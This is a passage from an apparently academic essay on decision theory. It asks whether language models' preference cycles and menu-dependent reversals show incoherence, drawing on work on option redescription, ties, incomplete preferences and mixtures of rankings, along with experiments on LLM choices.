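Kops and Tsakas prove that choices fit this theory exactly when they satisfy a condition called *No Shifted Cycles*. If the AI chooses Cedar from one menu and Ash from a larger menu that contains the first, we can infer that it ranks Ash above Cedar. It must have considered Cedar to choose it from the smaller menu, so by monotonicity it also considered Cedar on the larger one, where it chose Ash instead. The condition requires that these inferred rankings never form a cycle. The choices in the table satisfy it, because the inferred rankings put Ash above Birch and Birch above Cedar.

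The first row of the table shows a drawback of this explanation. When the user offers only Ash, the AI recommends Cedar, which isn't on the menu. The explanation requires something like this to happen on at least one menu. If the AI chose each hotel when that hotel was the only one on offer, it would consider the hotel there and, by monotonicity, on every longer menu that includes it. It would then never overlook a hotel, so as long as it named only hotels on the menu, it would always name the best of them, and its choices could contain no cycles or reversals. Kops and Tsakas prove a result of this kind for AIs whose interpretations are both monotone and grounded in the actual menu.

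Researchers rarely give a model a menu with only one option, so most experiments can't rule out the explanation that each menu offers different options. This explanation is more plausible when the prompt describes the menu in general terms, such as "the economics literature", than when it names two hotels. If an AI recommends Cedar to someone who can only book Ash, that is a more basic problem than a preference cycle.

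Kops and Tsakas also consider the case without monotonicity, where misreading can explain any set of choices in which the AI always names an option on the menu. We then can't infer anything about the AI's ranking from those choices. We can therefore use the theory to learn about the AI's preferences only if we have independent reason to think that it misreads menus in an orderly way.

The paper contains no experiments, and it doesn't strictly deny the sameness premise. Ash is the same hotel throughout the table, and only the set of hotels that the AI considers changes. The false assumption is that the AI chose from the menu the user gave it. By contrast, the assistant with the woman's posts considers every option on the menu, but sending the summary is worth less to it once the user has asked for her address.

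### Different options that are equally good

To explain a reversal, it isn't enough to show that the options in two menus are different. They must also not be equivalent. Suppose a model chooses B from {A, B} but A from {A, B, C}. Call the options in the pair A₂ and B₂, and those in the larger menu A₃ and B₃. The model's choices show that B₂ ≻ A₂ and A₃ ≻ B₃, which is no contradiction if these are four different options. But if A₂ is equivalent to A₃ and B₂ to B₃, then

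A₃ ≻ B₃ ∼ B₂ ≻ A₂ ∼ A₃

and the model prefers A₃ to itself. The reversal is as inconsistent as it would have been with identical options.

The defender therefore has to show that adding C made A better, or B worse, by enough to change which of them is preferable. In the restaurant, suppose the frog's legs had raised the chance of a good steak only from 50% to 55%. "Steak" would be a slightly different option, but it would be worth 5.5 and the fish would still be worth 6, so the diner would have no good reason to switch. Similarly, if the option added to the assistant's menu were translating the summary into French, the prompt would be different, but the user would seem no more likely to be a stalker, so the assistant would have no good reason to end the conversation.

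In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' formal framework, the apple from one basket and the apple from another are different options if the two choices differ in any feature relevant to the chooser's criteria, even if the chooser has no reason to prefer one to the other. Suppose it is rude to take the only pear at a party, and just as rude to take one of many pears when the hostess has grown the apples herself. These are different options because they are rude in different ways, but they are equivalent to a guest who enjoys both pears equally and cares only about how rude he is.

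Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that describing options more finely can remove violations of consistency but never create them. Someone defending the choices as consistent therefore always has a reason to draw more distinctions, and without some limit on which differences count, they could excuse any choice.

Broome makes a similar point about Maurice. According to Filipović, Broome thinks we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He regards this as essentially the same as dividing outcomes as finely as we like but requiring a rational person to be indifferent between them unless they differ in that way. If there were no good reason to care about the difference between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, the first approach would treat them as identical and the second would treat them as equivalent. The cycle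 would remain in both cases.

Maurice can tell us that he cares about cowardice, and we can judge whether that is a good reason. It is harder to know what matters to a language model, because its choices are often the main evidence of its preferences. A reversal can't by itself show that the options weren't equivalent, since the reversal is what we are trying to explain. Hudík notes in *When X Becomes x′* that even for human choosers, theorists have relied on intuition and have no systematic account of when an option stays the same from one menu to another. For the assistant, we could at least ask it to estimate the probability that the user means harm, in separate sessions with and without the request for the address. If the request raised its estimate from 2% to 40%, we would have evidence of a relevant difference that didn't come from the reversal.

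## The view that the choices do not come from one strict ranking

Even if Ash is the same hotel in every menu, a model's choices conflict only if each one expresses a strict preference and all of them come from one ranking. A model might name Ash because the prompt required an answer, because it could not compare Ash with Birch, or because it happened to use one of several rankings. Its choices could then cycle or reverse even though none of its preferences conflict.

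### Ties

A model that is indifferent between two options must still name one if the prompt requires a choice, and its answer then reveals nothing about its preferences. Suppose a model is indifferent between three hotels, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and always names whichever comes first in the question. If an experimenter asks "Ash or Birch?", "Birch or Cedar?" and "Cedar or Ash?", the answers will form a cycle every time she repeats the questions.

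A win rate near 100% with the options shown in a single order does not prove a strict preference. When Buchanan and Foster listed the same portfolio twice, nine of their twelve models still favoured one of the two option letters by more than 95 to 5 on average.

Ties explain reversals more easily than they explain cycles. Suppose a model has one ranking, perhaps with ties, and never picks an option that it ranks below another on the menu. If it picks A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B}, then A and B must be tied, but C can be tied with them or ranked anywhere below them. If it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, then all three must be tied, so a single strict preference among them would rule out this explanation of the cycle.

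A slight improvement to one option should also break a tie. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, an extra $100 should decide its choice. The ladder experiment made many such small improvements, and plain ties don't fit its results well. Ajayi and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that settled ties by position would have had a win rate of 0.5, but most win rates were near 0 or 1. Ties could explain this only if the models settled them by something that stays with the option when the order changes, such as its wording.

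### Options that the chooser can't rank

The chooser may instead have not ranked two options at all, which is called a preferential gap. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley imagines someone who is choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari and finds their virtues impossible to compare. A £10 discount on the scuba holiday would improve it, but would probably not settle the choice.

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes the general pattern. The chooser has no preference between A and B. They prefer A⁺, a slightly better version of A, to A, and likewise prefer B⁺ to B. Yet they have no preference between A⁺ and B, or between A and B⁺. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

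If we force such a person to choose, they might take the full-price scuba holiday over the safari, and then take the safari over the discounted scuba holiday. They would also take the discounted scuba holiday over the full-price one, of course. Together the three choices look like a cycle:

discounted scuba → full-price scuba → safari → discounted scuba

Each arrow points from the chosen option to the rejected one, but only the first arrow represents a preference. The other two represent choices between holidays that the chooser hasn't ranked.

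Unranked pairs matter for every test that improves one option and checks whether the model still chooses it. Ajayi and colleagues cite Hare for the rule behind their ladders, that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The rule follows from transitivity, so it applies even to a model that leaves many pairs unranked. But a model forced to choose between A and B may pick A without preferring it. If a model does not rank ten minutes of human happiness against the life of an alligator, it can choose the happiness at one step of the ladder and the alligator at the next step up without contradicting itself.

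Some of the ladder results fit this explanation. The models nearly always chose the better of two steps on the same ladder, as someone who reliably prefers A⁺ to A would. Their failures against outside statements were concentrated in subjects on which people disagree. With reasoning on, 89% of curves were monotone for ladders about life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on life and species from 56% to 90%, but its score on religion only from 7% to 10%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains real disagreement about values on these subjects, and that the models may be reproducing it faithfully. If two things can't be ranked, thinking about them more shouldn't produce a ranking. But there were so few ladders on religion and personal freedom that a few awkward statements could account for the difference.

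The decisiveness of the answers is harder to explain. The online post *why not subagents* discusses agents that reliably choose A⁺ over A but choose stochastically between A and B, and between A⁺ and B. If a model behaved like this, its win rates against outside statements would often be middling. At temperature 0 they might not be, because the model can't vary its answer to the same prompt. But its pick would also have to be the same in both orders, so something about the two statements must be deciding it. That could be a real preference or a reaction to length or phrasing, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

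A model can also lack a preference without being justified in lacking one. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes ambivalence, a psychological state of the chooser, from the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of parity, a relation between the values of the options that is distinct from better, worse and equal. Ambivalence is enough to explain a model's choices, but to defend them as reasonable, we would also want something about the options to justify the ambivalence. For example, a model with no preference between a headache and a lost limb would be making a mistake, even if it never contradicted itself.

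### Several rankings

An agent with gaps in its preferences can behave exactly like one that has several complete rankings. Take these two rankings, each with a probability of one half:

- discounted scuba, full-price scuba, safari
- safari, discounted scuba, full-price scuba

A chooser that draws one of these rankings at random for each decision will always take the discount, and will choose between the safari and either scuba holiday as if by tossing a coin. *Why not subagents* describes this behaviour. More generally, for any set of transitive strict preferences with gaps, some collection of complete rankings agrees on exactly those preferences.

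Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether models' choices come from several rankings in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had the larger population and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared every one of the 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

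They began by asking whether noise around one ranking could account for the answers. To measure how far the win rates depart from strong stochastic transitivity, they sort the items by average win rate and compute

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

where T is the set of triples in sorted order and $p_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which i beats j. If Ash beats Birch 75% of the time and Birch beats Cedar 75% of the time, but Ash beats Cedar only 60% of the time, the triple contributes 0.15. To see how large D could be by chance, they assumed that the win rate for a pair depends only on the gap between the two items' averages, fitted a rising curve to that relationship and simulated a thousand data sets from it.

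The observed value of D was higher than chance would explain in nearly every case. It was still too high within each combination of wording and order, so the excess didn't come from pooling different prompts. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

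Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain such data under any independent, identically distributed noise. They say this rules out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, but that model gives each outcome its own variance, so its noise is not identically distributed. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Ash then beats Birch 92% of the time and Birch beats Cedar 63% of the time, but Ash beats Cedar only 74% of the time. The triple contributes 0.18 to D even though all three percentages come from one set of mean utilities. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is better evidence against a single ranking, because a Thurstonian model can't produce a majority cycle.

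Their alternative is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

For each answer, the language model draws ranking k with probability $\pi_k$. It then tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows the scores θ that ranking k gives the two items. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because language models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random.

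They call the single-ranking models they reject "random utility models". Economists generally use this term more widely, for models of any chooser whose utilities vary at random from one choice to the next, so a mixture of rankings is also a random utility model. Rejecting the single-ranking models is therefore not evidence against random utility theory as a whole.

They count the rankings with an effective number that allows for unequal weights. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, while two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. In the estimates below, an asterisk means the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

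| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

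In most cases, the mixture also predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and populations.

This is good evidence that some models' choices look as if they came from more than one ranking, which is all that Chawla and colleagues claim. The exact numbers are less reliable. The procedure allowed at most five rankings, so 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the maximum, and in tests on artificial data it recovered up to four rankings well but had difficulty with five. A model near the maximum might have five rankings, or it might be inconsistent in a way that no short list of rankings describes.

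The eight estimates of 1.00 are a bigger problem for the theory. If several rankings caused the excess inconsistency, it should disappear where the procedure finds only one, but it remains. Gemma 4 had one ranking on the Moral Machine, yet its excess for a fixed wording and order (0.033) was larger than that of GPT-OSS (0.026), which had nearly four. OLMo's excess on half-lives was 0.077 with one ranking, while Qwen 2.5's was 0.055 with more than four. Something other than a mixture must cause the excess in these cases, and it could also cause it in the others. Chawla and colleagues say that they can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated between comparisons, and that nobody has checked the inferred rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

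A ranking also need not represent a point of view. Applied to people's answers on the Moral Machine, the method found one ranking, with 59% of the weight, that protects children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, that protects doctors and executives at their expense. Both are recognisable moral outlooks. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first, but Gemma 3's two main rankings resemble neither and are hard to interpret.

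### A reversal without a cycle

Having several rankings can also make a model reverse its choice even when its pairwise choices are transitive. In this example, the model has three rankings, and we look at its most likely answer to each menu.

| Ranking | Probability | A, B or C | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | A | A | A | B |
| B, C, A | 0.35 | B | B | C | B |
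| C, B, A | 0.25 | C | B | C | C |
| **Likeliest answer** | | **A (0.40)** | **B (0.60)** | **C (0.60)** | **B (0.75)** |

The pairwise answers rank B first, C second and A last, but when all three are offered, A is the most likely pick. A has the most first places, but every other ranking puts it last. When C is removed, the ranking that had C first now has B first, so A loses to B. Elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins have the same weakness, since a third candidate can take enough votes from one rival for the other to win.

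A, B and C stay the same from one menu to another here, and every ranking obeys contraction consistency. If the model used the same ranking for both menus, its preference would never reverse. The reversal comes from treating the most likely answer to each menu as the preference of a single chooser.

The effect also appears in sampled output. With one sampled answer per menu, the model will pick A from the three and B from the pair 24% of the time (0.40 × 0.60), and B from the three and A from the pair 14% of the time (0.35 × 0.40). Removing C lowers the odds of A against B from 1.14 to 0.67, so this model breaks Luce's rule as well.

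However, a fixed mixture can't produce every kind of reversal. Adding C can move A out of first place in some rankings, but it can't move A into first place in a ranking that puts B above A. So adding C can lower A's probability or leave it unchanged, as it does here at 0.40, but it can't raise it.

The same reasoning shows that a mixture of rankings explains Buchanan and Foster's results poorly. Any ranking that values return and dislikes risk will put their inferior third portfolio last, so adding it should not change the odds between the original two. The odds did change, even though all twelve models favoured the better portfolio in separate tests where one had a higher return and lower risk. To explain this with several rankings, we would have to assume that some of them ignore return and risk, or that the menu affects which ranking the model uses.

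### Duplicates and split votes

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's rule fails when two options are nearly the same. His example began with a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added the same symphony with a different conductor as a third option. The economist Daniel McFadden's version, which uses buses, is better known.

A traveller goes by car 45% of the time and by red bus 55% of the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. A sensible traveller would still go by car 45% of the time and take each bus 27.5% of the time, because a new colour is no reason to drive less. Luce's rule instead predicts 29% for the car and 35.5% for each bus, because it keeps the odds of car against red bus at 45 to 55 and the traveller must choose the two buses equally often.

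The car is now the most likely choice from the menu of three, although the traveller is more likely to choose the red bus when those two are the only options. This menu reversal doesn't require the traveller to like buses any less. We can describe the traveller as having two rankings, one with the car on top and one with the two buses tied on top, so the example combines a mixture of rankings with a tie.

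Menus for language models can contain near-duplicates too. If two of the five films on a list in Upadhyay's experiment belonged to the same series, a model that tended to favour that series might split its choices between them, and removing one could make the other the most frequent choice. Whether this explains many of the reversals depends on how often the removed film had a close substitute on the list.

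A language model can also split the probability of a single option, because it assigns probability to pieces of text and an answer can usually be written in more than one way. The letter A and the letter A with a space before it can be separate tokens. Suppose a model gives them 0.30 and 0.25, and gives B, which has only one form, 0.45. Greedy decoding will output B, even though the answers meaning A have a total probability of 0.55.

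Buchanan and Foster guard against this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same letter. For Llama 3.1, seven tokens count as A and eight as B. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that stood for neither letter. They note that some models put a formatting symbol, such as an asterisk, in front of the label. Such an answer may go on to name A or B, but its probability counts towards neither. So differently written answers do compete for probability in real models, although this result doesn't show that the competition ever changed which option was more probable.

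The risk is greater when a model answers in its own words. "The red bus", "by bus" and "I'd take the bus" all express the same choice, while "the car" might be the only common way to express the other. An experimenter who samples many answers and sorts them by meaning will find that the bus is ahead, but one who reads only the most probable answer may not.

### Whether several rankings make one coherent agent

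A critic can accept all of this and still call the model incoherent. A committee's decisions can go round in a circle even if every member has a sensible ranking, and the members' consistency is no comfort to the people who have to live with those decisions. A model's users are in a similar position because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives only one sampled answer, which may come from any of the rankings.

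The best reply is that an agent can be consistent without ranking everything. Such an agent has several rankings and prefers one option to another only when they all agree. Where they disagree, it has no preference and may pick either option. Its preferences therefore contain no cycles. Bradley uses the example of choosing a holiday to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can also be rational over a sequence of choices. *why not subagents* defends a similar position with the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows this rule can't be described as maximising a utility function, but the post argues that such an agent can still avoid bad sequences of trades if it looks ahead.

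The strength of this reply depends on how much the rankings agree. If they differ only over a few close calls, the model still has preferences about most choices. If one ranking puts children ahead of executives and another does the reverse, the rankings may agree on almost nothing. In that case, we could call the model coherent only by denying that it has any view about whom to save.

After a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models, Nottingham leans towards that second picture in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*. He borrows Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which survive reasonable changes of context and wording, and weak ones, which appear as averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. Both kinds can produce a high win rate. The reply to the critic works for a model with many strong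 preferences, but it becomes less interesting as their number falls.

It also works only where the chooser is free to pick. In the population task, DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one with the most weight. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". Several rankings may correctly describe how DeepSeek-R1 arrived at its answers, but cities have only one correct order by population, so the disagreement between the rankings is an error.

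## How finely options may be divided

Maurice's cycle became a consistent ranking once we counted staying at home as two options. We can make any choices consistent by dividing options in this way, so anyone who uses this defence for a language model needs a rule for when a division is legitimate. Much of the disagreement between the readings is about that rule.

### Why unlimited division excuses everything

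We can write each option as a pair (x, S), where x is the thing on offer and S is the menu it comes from. Ash from {Ash, Birch} and Ash from {Ash, Birch, Cedar} are then different options. This alone makes every possible set of choices consistent.

Contraction consistency applies only when one menu contains another. After the relabelling, each option's label includes the menu it comes from, so two different menus never share an option. Neither can contain the other, so no choices can violate the condition.

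For transitivity, let C(S) be the options that the chooser picks from S, and set

$$u(x,S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in C(S)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

These numbers rank all the relabelled options in a single transitive order, with ties, and the chooser takes the highest-numbered options from every menu. A chooser that made its choices by rolling a die once for each menu would pass the test as easily as one that chose carefully.

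The proof doesn't cover a model that picks Ash when asked "Ash or Birch?" and Birch when asked "Birch or Ash?". A menu is a set, so both questions offer the same menu. To treat those answers as consistent, we would have to include the whole prompt in each option's label. To treat two different answers to an identical prompt as consistent, we would have to add the trial number too, and then we could infer nothing about one choice from another.

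Much less division than this will excuse a single cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but has odd feelings about carmakers. He hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. If we count Fiat as two options, his choices fit a ranking:

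Fiat, against Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat, against Volkswagen

If we banned labels that merely name the alternative, Herb would soon find another label. He might believe that Italian shares do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War.

Decision theorists have worried about this for decades. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on redescription "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

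### Broome's requirements of indifference

John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) turns the worry into an argument about rationality. David Hume held that no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Extreme Humeans add no further requirement, while moderate Humeans hold that some *sets* of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The moderate position is attractive to anyone who wants to test a language model's coherence without first judging its values.

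Broome argues that nobody can hold this view. If choosers may divide options as they like, transitivity rules out nothing. For it to rule anything out, we must either refuse to count certain options as different or require a rational chooser to be indifferent between them. In Herb's case, that means telling him that he may not prefer Fiat against Renault to Fiat against Volkswagen. But this condemns a single preference regardless of his other preferences, which a Humean says we can't do.

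Broome accepts such *requirements of indifference*. He holds that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović adds that in *Weighing Goods* (1991) Broome calls such a difference a "justifier" and counts a difference as one if it makes the outcome better or worse.

Mamou and Filipović disagree about what Broome's principle implies even for Maurice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes it to make Maurice's two ways of staying at home identical. Filipović takes it to allow us to count them as different options if staying at home instead of climbing really would be cowardly. Filipović's reading fits the wording of the principle better, and it means that we can't apply the principle without deciding what is cowardly and whether cowardice matters.

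A moderate Humean might reply that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after he has divided his options. He ranks "home, having turned down Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank "home, having turned down Rome" above mountaineering. But nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning down mountaineering.

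Broome calls preferences that someone could act on *practical preferences*, and he points out that transitivity does not constrain them. Whatever a chooser's practical preferences are, we can always add impractical ones that complete a transitive ranking. The numbers 1 and 0 in the proof above do this by ranking options from different menus against each other, although no menu could include both. Transitivity is then a rule about preferences that never lead to a choice. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must permit any pattern of practical preferences, and so must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

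An experimenter can't offer a language model a choice between "Ash from a list of two" and "Ash from a list of three". Every choice that an experimenter can record is practical in Broome's sense. If Broome is right, a record of choices can show that a model is incoherent only if we first agree that some differences between menus shouldn't affect its preferences.

### Replies to Broome

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by taking impractical preferences seriously, meaning preferences between options a person could never actually choose between. Whenever Maurice could go mountaineering, staying at home would be cowardly, but he can still imagine comparing mountaineering with staying at home without cowardice. If he would rather be at home in that case, his preferences are transitive. If he had never noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about cowardice,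 they would be irrational.

Mamou responds with the example of Mauricette, who prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but in her case Rome is the option that needs to be divided, and Dreier's question about staying at home does not address it. A repaired test would have to cover every such comparison, which Mamou thinks would put too heavy a burden of proof on the chooser.

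The burden would be lighter for a language model, which can answer thousands of hypothetical questions. However, each question is another prompt, and the answers may depend on its order and wording. Filipović objects that Herb could also pass Dreier's test if he had the right imaginary preferences. A moderate Humean can accept this, having never claimed that odd preferences are irrational. But the objection confirms Broome's point that Herb's choices alone could never show that he is irrational.

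Mamou's own defence is that Broome blames decision theory for something outside its scope. To apply the theory, we need a description of the options that includes everything the chooser cares about. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" cover everything Maurice cares about, he is irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, the description with four options is the right one and he is rational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Deciding which one is right requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou says still has to be developed. Broome's argument therefore doesn't refute the moderate Humean, who makes a claim only about preferences under a given description.

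This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but it only moves the problem to an earlier stage, where someone has to choose the description. Mamou accepts that an argument like Broome's might succeed there. If the only rule at that stage is to include whatever the chooser cares about, Herb's description will include the rival carmaker, as Filipović points out.

Filipović proposes dividing options less finely. He counts options as people count goods, as things that someone could choose, exchange and end up with whatever the alternatives were. On this view, a stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different options, because their histories differ whatever else is on offer. But staying at home is the same option whatever Maurice could have done instead, so his preferences really are intransitive. Filipović accepts this but denies that they must be irrational, because he thinks rationality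 requires transitivity only in some settings. If he is right, we cannot conclude from a cycle in a model's choices that the model is irrational unless we also show that it was in a setting where transitivity is required.

### Three criteria and their limits

Baccelli and Mongin compare three criteria that the philosopher Lara Buchak drew from this debate. Each gives its own condition for counting two outcomes as separate:

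- It would be rational to prefer one to the other because of some difference between them (Broome).
- The chooser actually prefers one to the other (after Dreier).
- They differ in some property that the chooser wants or wants to avoid (after the philosopher Philip Pettit).

They find Broome's version ambiguous. Suppose someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Calling her rational could mean only that her choices make sense given that she wants to be polite, or it could mean that politeness is appropriate at that table. The second meaning raises a problem in one of Filipović's variations, where Maurice feels it would be silly to turn down the mountains and then watch a documentary about them at home. To know whether that feeling divides the option, we have to know whether it is a good enough reason to prefer one evening at home to the other, but the criterion was supposed to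 tell us that.

The first meaning is too permissive. Dreier objected that an outsider can often invent a preference that would make someone's choices consistent, but this doesn't show that the person has it. Similarly, we can imagine a reason for almost any reversal in a language model's choices, but being able to imagine one isn't evidence that the model has it.

Baccelli and Mongin prefer the second criterion for that reason, though using it means finding out whether the chooser notices a difference and whether she cares about it. For example, someone at a party may know which slice is polite to take and still take the biggest. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the third criterion adds much, because the properties people want are their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. When evidence about the chooser is missing, they allow a charitable guess in easy cases, such as that of a guest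 who stays at home after his host mentions cocaine.

They think all three criteria overlook more serious faults in how people redescribe options. Their main example is the French economist Maurice Allais's puzzle about bets, in which an urn holds 100 numbered balls.

| Bet (prizes in millions of francs) | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
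| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe bet in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same under both bets. Under a standard axiom, such prizes should make no difference to which bet one prefers. Defenders of the axiom reply that winning nothing on ball 11 is a worse outcome in the first choice than in the second, because the chooser gave up a guaranteed 100 and will regret it.

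Baccelli and Mongin object that this description is incomplete, because someone prone to regret would also regret taking the safe bet if ball 5 came up and they missed 500. They also find the redescription too easy, because it only stops the axiom from applying, whereas a good redescription would make the axiom *require* the choices. They recommend developing each redescription with the tools of decision theory to see whether it survives. Bossert and Suzumura's theory of forbidden choices does fit the polite guest into a proper theory, but her choices still satisfy contraction consistency only because that condition no longer applies to them.

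Their demand for completeness usefully constrains explanations of a model's choices. Suppose someone says that a model changed its film recommendation because it inferred from an added horror film that the user likes horror. The same inference should then affect its choice from every other list that contains the film, and the explanation should predict what the model recommends there.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in an online response to Baccelli and Mongin, would leave the description as fine as we like and constrain the utility function instead. Applied to a list of hotels, this might mean writing the utility of hotel x in position k as

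$$u(x,k) = v(x) + b(k)$$

and then deciding whether to allow b to vary. If b must be the same for every position, we have a requirement of indifference in numerical form. If b may vary, a model that always picks the first hotel can count as preferring first place. Wang and colleagues' term for order bias, α, plays the part of the difference between b(1) and b(2), and nothing in their formula settles whether it measures a taste or a fault.

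### Five changes to a prompt

Suppose a model chooses between Ash, the cheapest hotel, and Birch, the quietest. We then change the prompt in one of five ways, and its choice reverses. The table shows whether, under each criterion, the change would create different options and so explain the reversal. It combines Dreier's and Pettit's criteria, which usually agree.

| Change | Good reasons (Broome) | What the chooser cares about (Dreier, Pettit) | Goods people can exchange (Filipović) |
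|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | no | only if it cares about position | no |
| Paraphrase | no, if the meaning is the same | only if it cares about wording | no |
| Dominated third option | rarely | only if it cares about the comparison | no |
| Duplicate option | yes, by merging the copies | yes, if it is indifferent between the copies | yes, by merging the copies |
| Informative third option | yes, if the inference is reasonable | yes, if it drew the inference | no, but the choice may still be rational |

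Swapping the order gives the user the same two hotels, so Broome's criterion treats the options as the same. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), Broome accuses welfare economists of confusing what causes a preference with what is preferred. He was writing about other problems, but the distinction is useful here. If I want cake because I am hungry, my hunger explains the preference, but what I prefer is the cake. Similarly, being listed first may cause a model to choose Ash without being part of what it chooses. Dreier's criterion would divide the option only if the model wanted the first hotel *because* it was listed first. That is possible, but the reversal alone is poor evidence for it. Even if we don't divide the option, the model may not be incoherent, since it could be indifferent between the hotels and use their order to break the tie.

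Mamou discusses an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that bears on paraphrases. A disease threatens 600 people, and most people prefer a programme under which "200 people will be saved" to a one in three chance of saving everyone. When the first programme is described as one under which "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble. Mamou notes that this is inconsistent only if "be saved" and "not die" are equivalent descriptions. By Broome's criterion, they are equivalent if the same 200 people survive either way, because nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other. But "200 people will be saved" doesn't strictly rule out further survivors, while "400 people will die" allows at most 200. Before calling a model's reversal incoherent, we should check that the paraphrase hasn't changed what the prompt implies.

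A dominated option seldom gives anyone a reason to switch between the other options. Suppose a third hotel is more expensive, noisier and farther from the station than both Ash and Birch. A chooser might enjoy picking a hotel that is clearly better than another, and Dreier's criterion would allow options to be distinguished by that pleasure. But since the third hotel is worse than both, the pleasure should attach equally to Ash and Birch, and it explains a reversal only if it attaches more to one of them. The shifts in odds that Buchanan and Foster found when they added an inferior portfolio are therefore among the hardest results to excuse by dividing options.

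With duplicates, we may already have divided the options too finely. If we list Ash twice and the model splits its choices between the copies, as McFadden's traveller did between the red and blue buses, Birch may become the most frequent pick. Counting the copies as one option removes that reversal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' proof that finer descriptions never create violations applies to definite choices, not to the most frequent pick. Baccelli and Mongin remark that defenders of redescription never seem to have considered making descriptions coarser, which is the natural remedy here. Merging the copies works only if Ash's total stays about the same. It wouldn't help if Birch rose to 70%.

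A model that always names the first copy does not violate a requirement of indifference by doing so. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) recalls the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay and points out that an indifferent person would take one.

The informative option has the best excuse, and we may not even need to divide anything to make it. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou discusses, an option is a proposition, and its value is an average over the ways it could turn out to be true. For the assistant that could send a summary of a woman's posts, this gives:

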